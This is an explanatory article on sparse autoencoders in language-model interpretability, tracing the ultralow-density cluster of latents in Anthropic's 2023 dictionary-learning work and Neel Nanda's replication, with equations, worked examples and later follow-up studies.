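# The ultralow-density cluster of latents in early sparse autoencoders

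## How a sparse autoencoder works and how its latents' firing is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activations of a larger network and rebuilds them from a few active hidden units out of thousands. Recent papers mostly call these hidden units latents, but papers from 2023 call them features or autoencoder neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a neural network compute, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic plotted how often each latent fired, and many of the plots had two peaks. They named the latents in the peak at the lower frequency the ultralow-density cluster. These latents fired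 on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none had a meaning that anyone could identify.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that its layers then transform. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, some of these layers are MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, whose units are the model's neurons. Transformers are hard to interpret partly because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The image model Inception v1 also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

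The proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could work. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are nearly perpendicular. A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 exactly perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature makes others look slightly active, which is called interference. If each feature is present only rarely, two are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can remove the small amounts of noise that remain. In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were always present, but with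 sparser features it began to store extra ones at angles that were no longer right angles.

These were tiny networks with synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Superposition also need not be the only cause of mixing. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that can only be on or off, with four mutually exclusive contexts that each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires in one context and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires in two, so training to predict the next token can favour a mixed neuron even without superposition. Still, if superposition accounts for much of the mixing, the units to look for are directions in activation space, and an SAE is a way of finding candidates for them.

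### The 2023 sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They used about 8 billion activation vectors, one per token, and built SAEs with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. The one they examined most closely, called A/1, has 4,096. Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes

```
z = W_e (x − b_d) + b_e
f = ReLU(z)
r = W_d f + b_d
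```

The vector x has n entries, one per transformer neuron, and f has m entries, one per latent. The decoder bias b_d is a learned vector with n entries. The SAE subtracts b_d from x before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the latents only need to represent how x differs from a typical activation. This subtraction is called the pre-encoder bias. Bricken and colleagues initialized b_d to the geometric median of their data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points.

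W_e is the m × n matrix of encoder weights. Row i is the encoder direction of latent i, and its dot product with x − b_d measures how far the centred activation points in that direction. The encoder bias b_e adds one number per latent, and a negative bias sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed for the latent to activate. The sums of the dot products and biases are the pre-activations z. ReLU replaces every negative entry of z with zero, which gives the activations f. W_d is the n × m matrix of decoder weights. Column i is the decoder direction of latent i, a unit vector that the latent multiplies by its activation and adds to the reconstruction r.

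Training adjusts all four sets of weights to lower the average, over the data, of

```
‖x − r‖² + λ ‖f‖₁
```

The left term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The right term is the L1 penalty, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all latent activations and the coefficient λ sets the trade-off between making that sum smaller and reconstructing the activation accurately. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the n entries of the activation vector but sum the penalty over the latents. If their value of λ is copied into code that sums both, the penalty is n times too weak, a factor of 512 for their transformer.

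The decoder columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by including each column's length in the penalty instead.

A toy SAE with two inputs and three latents illustrates the full forward pass. Let x = (1.7, 2.1) and b_d = (0.5, 0.5), so the centred activation x − b_d is (1.2, 1.6), and let every encoder bias be −0.1.

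| Latent | Encoder direction | Pre-activation | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1.5, 1) | −0.3 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 fires. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.64, 2.02), which misses x by (0.06, 0.08). The squared error, averaged over the two entries, is 0.005. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.19, so the loss for this token is 0.195.

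An activation of 2.0 would have rebuilt x perfectly, but the penalty alone would then have been 0.2. At this λ, a slightly inaccurate reconstruction gives the lowest total loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) identify this as a defect of the L1 penalty, which pushes all positive activations towards zero, including those the reconstruction needs. They treat the 2023 design as a baseline and replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Another later variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

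In the table, latents 1 and 2 have encoder directions that differ from their decoder directions. If the encoder and decoder shared weights, as they do in many autoencoders, all three latents would fire, with activations of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, and the reconstruction would overshoot the centred activation by almost a factor of two. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that latents with closely related decoder directions in their trained SAEs had encoder directions that were further apart, which reduces crosstalk between the latents. A latent's encoder direction and bias determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it then adds to the reconstruction.

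### Density and the density histogram

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens in a sample on which its activation is above zero. An activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle beneath the lungs) that fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, a density of about 0.0003. It was one of the most interpretable latents in that SAE, and the paper found no correlation between density and interpretability. A latent for a concept that is rare in the data should fire rarely, so a low density is not in itself a defect.

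Densities spread over many orders of magnitude. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" only if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. Most of Bricken and colleagues' latents had densities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. A histogram with a hundred equal-width bars from 0 to 1 would put all of these in the first bar. A density histogram therefore has the base-10 logarithm of density on its horizontal axis, which gives each factor of ten the same width, and the number of latents on its vertical axis. The radiology latent would be at −3.5 on the horizontal axis.

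Bricken and colleagues used these histograms as a quick check on training. They supposed that a language model contains features of widely varying frequency and that an SAE has more trouble finding the rare ones because it sees fewer examples of them. So they looked at how many latents a run had recovered and how low those latents' densities were. They described their evidence that this tracked SAE quality as anecdotal.

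Zero has no logarithm, so a latent that never fired is missing from a histogram of log densities unless whoever draws it picks an arbitrary place for it. The lowest nonzero density that can be measured with N tokens is 1/N, and estimates just above that limit are rough. A latent with a true density of 10⁻⁷ fires an average of 10 times in 100 million tokens, but a count of 7 or 13 would not be unusual.

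### Dead latents and the probability of silence

A latent that did not fire on any token of a stated sample is a dead latent. Such latents tend to stay dead because of how training works. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the encoder direction w_i of latent i, the chain rule gives, on each token,

```
gradient for w_i = (∂loss/∂f_i) × (slope of ReLU at z_i) × (x − b_d)
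```

The slope of ReLU is 1 where z_i is positive and 0 where it is negative. On a token where the latent does not fire, the gradients for its encoder weights and bias are therefore zero, even if the SAE has reconstructed the activation badly and the latent could have helped. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because it is proportional to f_i, which is zero. The L1 penalty has no effect either, since it acts on the encoder through the same slope. A latent that fires rarely seldom receives a gradient. Bricken and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 tokens, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would receive one in about one batch out of 1,200.

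Without a change to its own weights, a dead latent can recover only through the shared bias b_d. The active latents keep changing b_d, and each change shifts every latent's pre-activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that if the average activation lies far from zero compared with the variation between tokens, latents that point away from the average start out silent on every input and recover only as b_d slowly moves towards that average. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand cut the share of latents that were dead at the start on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Most of their SAEs used TopK, where a latent can also die by never ranking among the k largest,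 though they report that the core findings hold for other designs. However, in the SAEs of *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), most of the units that ended up dead when the inputs lay far from zero had been alive at the start of training.

Whether a latent counts as "dead" depends on the size of the sample. In A/1, 168 of the 4,096 latents did not fire on any of 100 million examples. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both call a latent dead after it has not fired for 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on synthetic data, used a sample of 1 million and noted that some of the latents it counted as dead did still fire occasionally.

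How much a silent sample proves follows from a short calculation. Suppose a latent has density p and the tokens are independent draws. The probability that it stays silent on one token is 1 − p, and on N tokens it is (1 − p)^N. The logarithm of that is N ln(1 − p), and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence

```
P(silent on N tokens) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)
```

The chance that a latent with density p never fires on N tokens depends only on pN, the expected number of firings. A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 1 million tokens, and so of being counted as dead. In a sample of 10 million tokens, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. When pN is 3, the chance is about 5%, so a latent's never firing on N tokens is good evidence that its density is below 3/N. For the 168 dead latents of A/1, that limit is 3 × 10⁻⁸.

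Tokens from the same text are not independent draws. A latent for Hebrew script may fire dozens of times in one document and then not fire for thousands of documents, so a sample that takes many tokens from each text can miss it more easily than the formula predicts. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their training data so that each batch mixed tokens from many texts, and for the 100 million tokens behind their visualisations they took only ten from each text. That sample still covers only 10 million texts, so for a latent that fires on all ten tokens from a text or on none, it is equivalent to 10 million independent draws. If such a latent never fires in the sample, the upper limit on its density is 3 × 10⁻⁷ rather than 3 × 10⁻⁸.

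## The second peak in Anthropic's 2023 histograms

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, that differed only in random seed. They chose such a small model partly because it probably represents fewer features than a larger one, so an SAE of modest size might find them all. They then trained a series of SAEs on each transformer's activations, varying the number of latents and the L1 coefficient λ between runs and never using the same activation vector twice within a run. Run A/16, for example, is SAE run number 16 on transformer A. In an appendix they plotted density histograms for every run on transformer A, and many of these had two peaks.

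### Run A/16

Bricken and colleagues' main example is A/16. Its lower peak is around a density of 10⁻⁷, or one token in ten million, and its upper peak is around 10⁻⁵. Over the 8 billion tokens of a training run, a latent at the lower peak fires about 800 times and one at the upper peak about 80,000 times. They called the upper group the high-density cluster, although they noted that its densities are also very low in absolute terms.

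"Towards Monosemanticity" adds in a footnote that the high-density cluster may itself have two peaks, one around 10⁻⁵ and one around 10⁻³, and that Anthropic was still investigating the split. Anthropic found almost all the latents in this cluster interpretable, so it had no reason to think either half was a defect. A gap in a density histogram therefore does not show that the latents on one side are worthless, and the case against the ultralow-density cluster has to rest on other properties of its latents.

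### Neither meaningful nor dead

Ideally, Bricken and colleagues write, every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. The loss function gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that on some token the other latents leave an error e, and that a latent with unit decoder direction d fires with activation f. The latent changes the loss by

```
(‖e − f d‖² − ‖e‖²)/n + λf = (f² − 2f(e·d))/n + λf
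```

where n is the number of transformer neurons. This change is negative for some positive f only if e·d is greater than nλ/2. In other words, the error has to extend far enough along the latent's decoder direction to pay for the L1 penalty. In the series of runs that includes A/1, n is 512 and λ is 0.004, so the error has to extend more than about 1.02 along d.

Training should keep a latent that often meets this condition, because it lowers the loss. If a latent never meets the condition, it raises the loss every time it fires, so training should reduce its activations until it stops firing. Some latents did end up completely unused, but many others kept firing on a tiny number of tokens without any apparent meaning. Bricken and colleagues tentatively named this third category the "ultralow density cluster".

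Some of these latents may have been dying. When Bricken and colleagues trained for more steps, more of the ultralow-density latents died. Latents that fire so rarely seldom receive a gradient, so their last firings could take a long time to disappear. The researchers call such latents "de facto dead" and note that a count of dead latents misses them. They therefore preferred to judge changes to the training method by counting the latents in the high-density cluster. One such change was resampling, which resets dead latents so that they can learn something else.

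### What the A/1 scores leave out

For A/1, Bricken and colleagues give exact counts.

| Group | Latents | Share of A/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead: silent on all 100 million examples | 168 | 4.1% |
| Ultralow: density below 10⁻⁶, with other atypical properties | 292 | 7.1% |
| All others | 3,636 | 88.8% |

The top two rows are not sharply separated, and some of the 168 dead latents may belong with the 292. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would almost certainly fire at least once on 100 million independent tokens. But the sample took ten tokens from each text, so a latent with that density that fires on either all ten or none would have about a 37% chance of never firing in the sample.

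Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their later analyses, including the interpretability scores, the paper's best-known result. One author scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and transformer neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In a separate automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge which tokens the latent made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

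These figures describe only the 3,636 latents that remained, so the exclusion could have made the SAE look better than it was. Even if all 460 excluded latents had scored zero in the human test, the median for the whole SAE would be the score at roughly the 44th percentile of the remaining latents, instead of the 50th. If Claude had done no better than chance on the excluded latents, its average would fall from 74% to about 71%. Under these assumptions, latents in A/1 would still look far more interpretable than neurons.

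When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with A/1's reconstruction of them, the transformer kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The 292 ultralow-density latents are together active on at most 0.03% of tokens, so they cannot have contributed much to this headline figure.

Excluding the cluster would matter much more in a wider SAE. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan look back on these runs and write that most latents in very wide SAEs ended up in the ultralow-density cluster. They considered this a barrier to scaling, because the cluster took up most of the SAE's capacity. In such an SAE, most latents would be uninterpretable, and an interpretability score that left out the cluster would cover only the minority outside it.

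### Separating clusters that overlap

In many of the early small-scale experiments, density alone separated the two clusters perfectly. In runs with many latents and a large L1 coefficient λ, the clusters often overlap. Bricken and colleagues do not explain the overlap, but both settings could plausibly produce it. They found that wider SAEs pick up rarer features, which extends the high-density cluster to lower densities. A larger λ also raises the threshold nλ/2, so activating even a useful latent lowers the loss on fewer tokens. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁶ might then represent a rare feature or no feature.

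To tell such latents apart, Bricken and colleagues plotted each latent's density alongside its encoder bias, which sets its firing threshold, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. The dot product measures how much the latent's pre-activation rises when the SAE's input moves one unit along the decoder direction. It is clearly positive for a latent that adds to the reconstruction roughly what it detects in the input.

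When a latent's encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of zero, its output can make the reconstruction worse. For example, suppose the encoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the decoder direction is (0.8, −0.6), and the centred activation is (1.2, 1.6). The latent responds strongly, but its output is perpendicular to the activation it is supposed to help reconstruct. If it is the only active latent and its activation is 1, the squared reconstruction error rises from 4 to 5. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) has an average absolute value of about 0.035, according to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026).

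When all three numbers were plotted together, the high-density cluster was clearly separable even in the runs where the densities overlapped. This is stronger evidence for two kinds of latent than the histogram is, because it means latents with similar firing rates can still have visibly different weights. However, Bricken and colleagues were still looking for a robust way to detect the cluster automatically.

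Jedryszek and Crook later used a related test, counting a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions was above 0.1. The similarities in their SAEs fell into two well-separated groups, so the exact cut-off made little difference. In one TopK SAE, trained with an extra penalty on the size of the weights, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents passed. Most of the others differed from the 2023 cluster in that their weights had shrunk to zero. Even among the latents that passed, the automated method used to interpret them produced no valid explanation for 115 of the 300 sampled.

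### The verdict and the evidence for it

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence that the ultralow-density latents had no meaning. They had looked at latents from both clusters and found almost all of the high-density ones interpretable and almost none of the ultralow-density ones. They had no scores to support this impression because they had left the ultralow-density latents out of both the human and the automated scoring.

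Scoring them would have been difficult in any case. The automated method normally used 34 examples of a latent firing to write an explanation and 30 more to test it, but a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires only about ten times in 100 million tokens. With so few examples, a person could also overlook a real pattern. One latent in A/1, outside the ultralow-density cluster, seemed arbitrary because it responded to only some strings in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The researchers eventually noticed that the strings it responded to were encoded ASCII text.

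Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster was apparently a by-product of SAE training and did not reflect anything real in the transformer. The latents' unusual weights and their deaths during longer training fit this conclusion, but they don't rule out that something in the transformer's activations helps produce the cluster. The researchers said they were still investigating its source. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication they published alongside the paper, leaned toward the opposite view because nearly all the latents in his cluster shared an encoder direction that reappeared with different random seeds.

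### Two-peaked similarity scores

Bricken and colleagues also suspected that the cluster might partly explain a pattern that Robert Huben had described in a forum report, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*. Huben compared the dictionaries of different SAEs, where a dictionary is the set of an SAE's decoder directions. For each latent i in one dictionary, he computed the maximum cosine similarity (MCS) with the latents j in another:

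```
MCS(i) = max over j of cos(d_i, d′_j)
```

An MCS near 1 means the other dictionary contains a close copy of the latent's decoder direction. Researchers hoped that a direction that several SAEs find independently is more likely to be a real feature of the language model.

Huben used six SAEs with between 256 and 8,192 latents, all trained on the same 128-neuron MLP layer of a six-layer transformer. When he compared the 1,024 latents of one SAE with the 8,192 latents of the largest, the scores had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. Chance alone produces a score of about 0.3. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 128 dimensions is typically about 0.09 in size, but the highest of 8,192 such similarities is nearly four standard deviations above zero, or about 0.33.

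Huben tested this by generating dictionaries of random vectors and computing the same scores. Below 0.5, the histograms for learned and random dictionaries were almost identical. He also found that the shift needed to match the distribution of learned scores to a random one was less than twice the shift needed to match one random distribution to another. A latent with a low score against one larger dictionary usually had a low score against another, so the result did not depend on a particular pair of SAEs.

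The share of latents with a close copy fell from over 90% in the SAE with 256 latents to under 25% in the one with 4,096, although the number of such latents still rose. Huben suggested that the low-scoring latents might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful latents that the larger SAE had failed to find. He had no evidence that favoured one of these explanations over the others.

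The ultralow-density cluster would fit this pattern if its latents had never learned useful decoder directions, because directions still close to their random starting values would score about 0.3. Anthropic noted in 2024 that the decoder directions in Nanda's cluster were indistinguishable from random. But Huben compared only directions and did not report how often his low-scoring latents fired. Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between the activations of each latent in A/1 and those of its closest match in an SAE trained on transformer B, but they had already excluded the ultralow-density latents, so this comparison cannot test their suspicion either. Over three quarters of the latents in Huben's 4,096-latent SAE had low scores, while only 11% of the latents in A/1 were dead or ultralow-density, though Huben's SAE was 32 times as wide as the layer it was trained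 on and A/1 only 8 times.

Low density could explain at most part of the two peaks that later comparisons found in similarity scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the language model Pythia 160M, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and found that only 42% had a close counterpart. Across nine SAEs, the latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any other SAE, which fits Bricken and colleagues' suspicion. But many other unmatched latents fired more often than the latents that every SAE shared, and some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

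Unmatched latents can also result from comparing SAEs of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. They interpreted these as new latents that the smaller SAE lacked, an interpretation close to Huben's third explanation.

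The largest comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), covers 96 TopK SAEs, each trained on the same GPT-2 activations with a different seed. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Latents in the smaller group fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. That average could include some extremely rare latents, but it is 18,000 times the density at A/16's lower peak.

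The decoder directions of these unstable latents were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same part with every seed. If Huben's low-scoring latents had been concentrated in this way, their chance matches should have been closer than those between random vectors, because directions have less room to differ in fewer dimensions. He found almost no difference. His low-scoring latents were therefore probably more like untrained directions, as Bricken and colleagues' explanation requires, than like the unstable latents of the 2026 SAEs.

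## Nanda's replication: one encoder direction, scattered decoder directions

Neel Nanda found the shared encoder direction when he repeated Anthropic's experiment on gelu-1l, a public one-layer transformer with 2,048 MLP neurons. He described it in October 2023 in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. The model's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that turns moderately negative inputs into small negative outputs instead of zeros. The model was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 80% web text and 20% Python code.

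Nanda's SAE had 16,384 latents, or eight per transformer neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's run A/1. He used an L1 coefficient of 3 × 10⁻³ and trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion. In his first few attempts, the L1 penalty was too strong and almost every latent died.

Nanda replicated the main result of the original paper. Of the first eight latents he examined outside the low-frequency cluster, six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and other text in title case. Another fired on phrases such as "and I" and made the token "'ll" more likely to come next. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, the transformer kept 92% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides over setting every activation to zero. Replacing each activation vector with the average one already keeps 25%, so the SAE recovered about 89% of the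 gap between that constant vector and the real activations.

### A cluster of about 9,800 latents

Nanda's density histogram had two clear peaks. He separated them at a density of 10⁻⁴, and about 60% of the latents (roughly 9,800) fell below that threshold. In A/1, only 7% of latents were ultralow-density and 4% were dead. Nanda found no dead latents.

These percentages are based on different definitions. Nanda's cutoff is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ used for A/1 by Bricken and colleagues, who also looked for other atypical properties. Even the upper peak of their run A/16 would fall below Nanda's cutoff. By the end of Nanda's run, most latents in his lower peak fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000, which is 300 to 1,000 times as often as latents at A/16's lower peak.

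The higher cutoff does not explain the whole difference. It fell between two separate peaks in Nanda's histogram, so the 60% were a distinct group and not the rarer half of a continuous spread. Nanda guessed that his method of resetting latents was the cause. He gave unwanted latents new random weights, whereas Anthropic's more complex scheme points them towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

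*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a forum post from December 2023, compares the two methods on several SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same transformer. Random weights slightly reduced the number of latents active per token but recovered much less of the transformer's performance. This makes Nanda's guess more plausible, but the post has no density histograms, and most of its runs used only about 245 million tokens. Nanda's shorter training could also have contributed, since Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more ultralow-density latents.

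The cluster contributed very little to the reconstruction. When Nanda removed all of it, about 60% of the SAE's latents, the share of performance recovered fell from 92% to 91%. Both figures are whole percentages, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points.

### Encoder directions

Nanda averaged the encoder directions of the cluster and measured each latent's cosine similarity with that mean. For 97.5% of the latents it was above 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 18 degrees. For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of

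```
1/√n = 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022
```

A similarity of 0.95 is about 43 standard deviations above chance. Each latent is included in the mean it is compared with, but among 9,800 random directions this would raise the similarity by only about 0.01. The encoder vectors varied more in length than in direction, and the distribution of their lengths had two peaks, which Nanda could not explain.

Latents that share an encoder direction should tend to fire together. Suppose that latent i has encoder vector s_i u, where u is the shared direction, of length 1, and s_i is the vector's length. The latent fires when

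```
s_i u·(x − b_d) + b_i > 0,   or equivalently   u·(x − b_d) > −b_i/s_i
```

where b_i is its encoder bias. Every latent in the cluster then measures the same quantity, u·(x − b_d), and differs only in the threshold −b_i/s_i. A latent with a low threshold fires on every token that activates one with a higher threshold, and on some others. A token whose activation lies far enough along u sets off nearly the whole cluster.

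Nanda found such a token, on which 95% of the cluster's 9,800 latents fired, or about 9,300 at once. Each latent had a density below 10⁻⁴, so a token would activate fewer than one of them on average.

### Decoder directions

Nanda found no such common direction among the cluster's decoder directions. A single direction accounted for very little of their variance, which fits Anthropic's later description of them as random. The decoder directions of the useful latents, outside the cluster, had slightly more in common. One reader of Nanda's post calculated that the cosine similarities between them had a variance of 0.002, four times the value for random directions.

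Another reader asked why the SAE would need so many different output vectors for latents that fire on the same inputs. A rough calculation supports the objection. If 9,300 latents fire with the same activation a and have random decoder directions of length 1, their outputs mostly cancel, and the sum has a length of only about √9300 × a, or 96a. One latent with an activation of 96a could add the same vector to the reconstruction for about a hundredth of the L1 penalty. Nanda replied that the latents might fire on somewhat different inputs, because their biases differ and their encoder directions are not quite identical, but said he was quite confused.

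A third reader plotted the encoder biases of Nanda's published SAE and the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions. The dot products looked much like those in Anthropic's plot, where they spread widely around zero for the ultralow-density cluster and were close to 1 for the other latents. One would expect a spread around zero if the encoder direction is fixed and the decoder directions are random.

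Anthropic's ultralow-density latents had large negative biases, which keep a latent from firing, but those in Nanda's SAE had biases no more negative than those of the other latents. Something else must have kept these latents from firing on most tokens. The most likely candidate is the encoder direction itself, if the centred activations of most tokens have a low or negative dot product with it.

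### Attempts to interpret the direction

Nanda found little pattern in the texts that activate the shared direction most strongly. Such texts might have shown what feature of the transformer the direction represents, if it represents one. Small edits that did not seem to change a text's meaning could lower the activation, which would be odd for a latent that detects a topic or a grammatical construction.

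He also checked whether the direction depended on only one or two transformer neurons, which would have made it easier to study, but it was spread over many. This alone does not make it unusual, since about 92% of latents outside the cluster also had decoder directions spread over many neurons. Roughly 4% depended mainly on one neuron, and another 4% on about ten.

To investigate the direction's role, Nanda next checked which output tokens it would make more likely, but he found only a correlation with tokens that begin with a space. The direction also did not match the average MLP activation or the main directions in which the activations vary, and it did not simply detect unusually long activation vectors. When a reader suggested that it might reflect how GELU neurons tend towards positive values, Nanda answered that he had found little when comparing it with the average activation.

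These failures rule out several simple explanations of the direction, but they do not prove that it is meaningless. Anthropic first proposed an identification in February 2024.

### A second seed and an orthogonal SAE

Nanda trained another SAE on the same transformer with a different random seed to test whether the direction was an accident of one training run. The same direction appeared again, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the means of the two clusters. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a close match in 2,048 dimensions, so the direction must come from something the two runs had in common.

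Nanda thought the common factor was probably the transformer, and that the direction was therefore "a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact". If the cluster had come only from the random starting weights, different seeds should have produced different directions.

But the two runs also had the same loss function and training method. If training pushes useless latents towards a direction that depends on the typical pattern of activations, every seed would lead to much the same direction, even if the transformer never used it to represent anything. So the agreement between seeds rules out a random artefact but not a systematic one. Nanda moved closer to this view in a later comment, where he guessed that the cluster was a strange artefact of SAE training that had picked up some strange property of transformers. He still called the agreement between seeds by far the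 weirdest result and doubted that the cluster could be just an artefact.

Nanda also tried to get rid of the cluster by forbidding its direction. He trained a new SAE and kept its weights orthogonal to the mean encoder direction u at every step. For an encoder vector w, this means removing the part that lies along u:

```
w ← w − (w·u) u
```

After this step w·u is zero, so moving the input along u no longer changes the latent's pre-activation. The new SAE still developed a low-frequency cluster. Its latents also had significant cosine similarities with one another, but they pointed in a new direction. If the original cluster had formed because thousands of latents were all detecting one feature along u, the cluster should have disappeared.

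This is evidence against the idea that the first direction had a special role in the transformer, because a cluster formed without it. The experiment does not rule this out, since a transformer could have several such directions. It also failed as a repair, because the SAE still had a large group of latents that were of little use.

### The late rise in density

The cluster's density rose during training. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda reset all latents with a density below 10⁻⁵ to new random weights. At around 1.6 billion tokens, near the thirteenth reset, the low-frequency latents began to fire more often. Once their densities passed 10⁻⁵, the resets no longer affected them. By 2 billion tokens, most had densities between 10^−4.5 and 10⁻⁴, still in a separate peak but moving upwards. From the saved checkpoints, Nanda thought the rise had started only late in training, though he was not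 certain.

Any latent that had kept a density below 10⁻⁵ until then must have received new random weights at roughly 1.5 billion tokens or later. It would then have turned towards the shared direction within the last few hundred million tokens. The strong agreement in Nanda's final SAE therefore did not need the whole training run to develop.

The rise also complicates the idea that the cluster consists of dying latents, which should fire less and less often. His run ended at 2 billion tokens, so it doesn't show whether the rise would have continued or reversed. His histograms from this period include a spike at −6.5 for latents that never fired, so his report of no dead latents may apply only to the finished SAE.

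The resets would also have erased the weights of any latent that represented a real feature but had a density below 10⁻⁵. Nanda acknowledged that this prevented his SAE from learning such features. His histogram therefore cannot show whether gelu-1l has meaningful features at those densities.

### A bug in the decoder lengths

Nanda also reported a bug that kept his code from fully enforcing the 2023 design's rule that every decoder direction has length 1. The code removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the decoder vector but did not reset the vector's length afterwards. A step of size ε at right angles to a vector of length 1 gives it a length of √(1 + ε²), so the lengths could still grow. He found that the lengths carried some real signal and warned that the bug might have affected his other results.

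The bug cannot be the general cause of ultralow-density clusters, because Bricken and colleagues found one in SAEs whose decoder vectors had length 1. It also cannot directly make the encoder directions similar, since cosine similarity ignores length. It could still have changed which latents became useful during training, and so how large the cluster grew.

### Other SAEs with fewer ultralow-density latents

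Nanda later trained SAEs on gelu-2l, a two-layer transformer, with the same training settings. He reported in a comment that they had some dead latents but fairly few ultralow-density ones. One SAE, which he thought was for the final layer, had no dead latents. So his settings don't always produce a cluster that takes up most of the SAE.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify because Nanda had changed two things. He used another transformer, and he trained the new SAEs on the MLP layer's output instead of its neuron activations. In gelu-1l, the layer's output weights turn 2,048 neuron activations into 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on the output. Nanda had suggested training on the output because an SAE would otherwise use capacity on those dimensions. He gave no exact counts for gelu-2l and did not train an SAE on its neuron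 activations for comparison.

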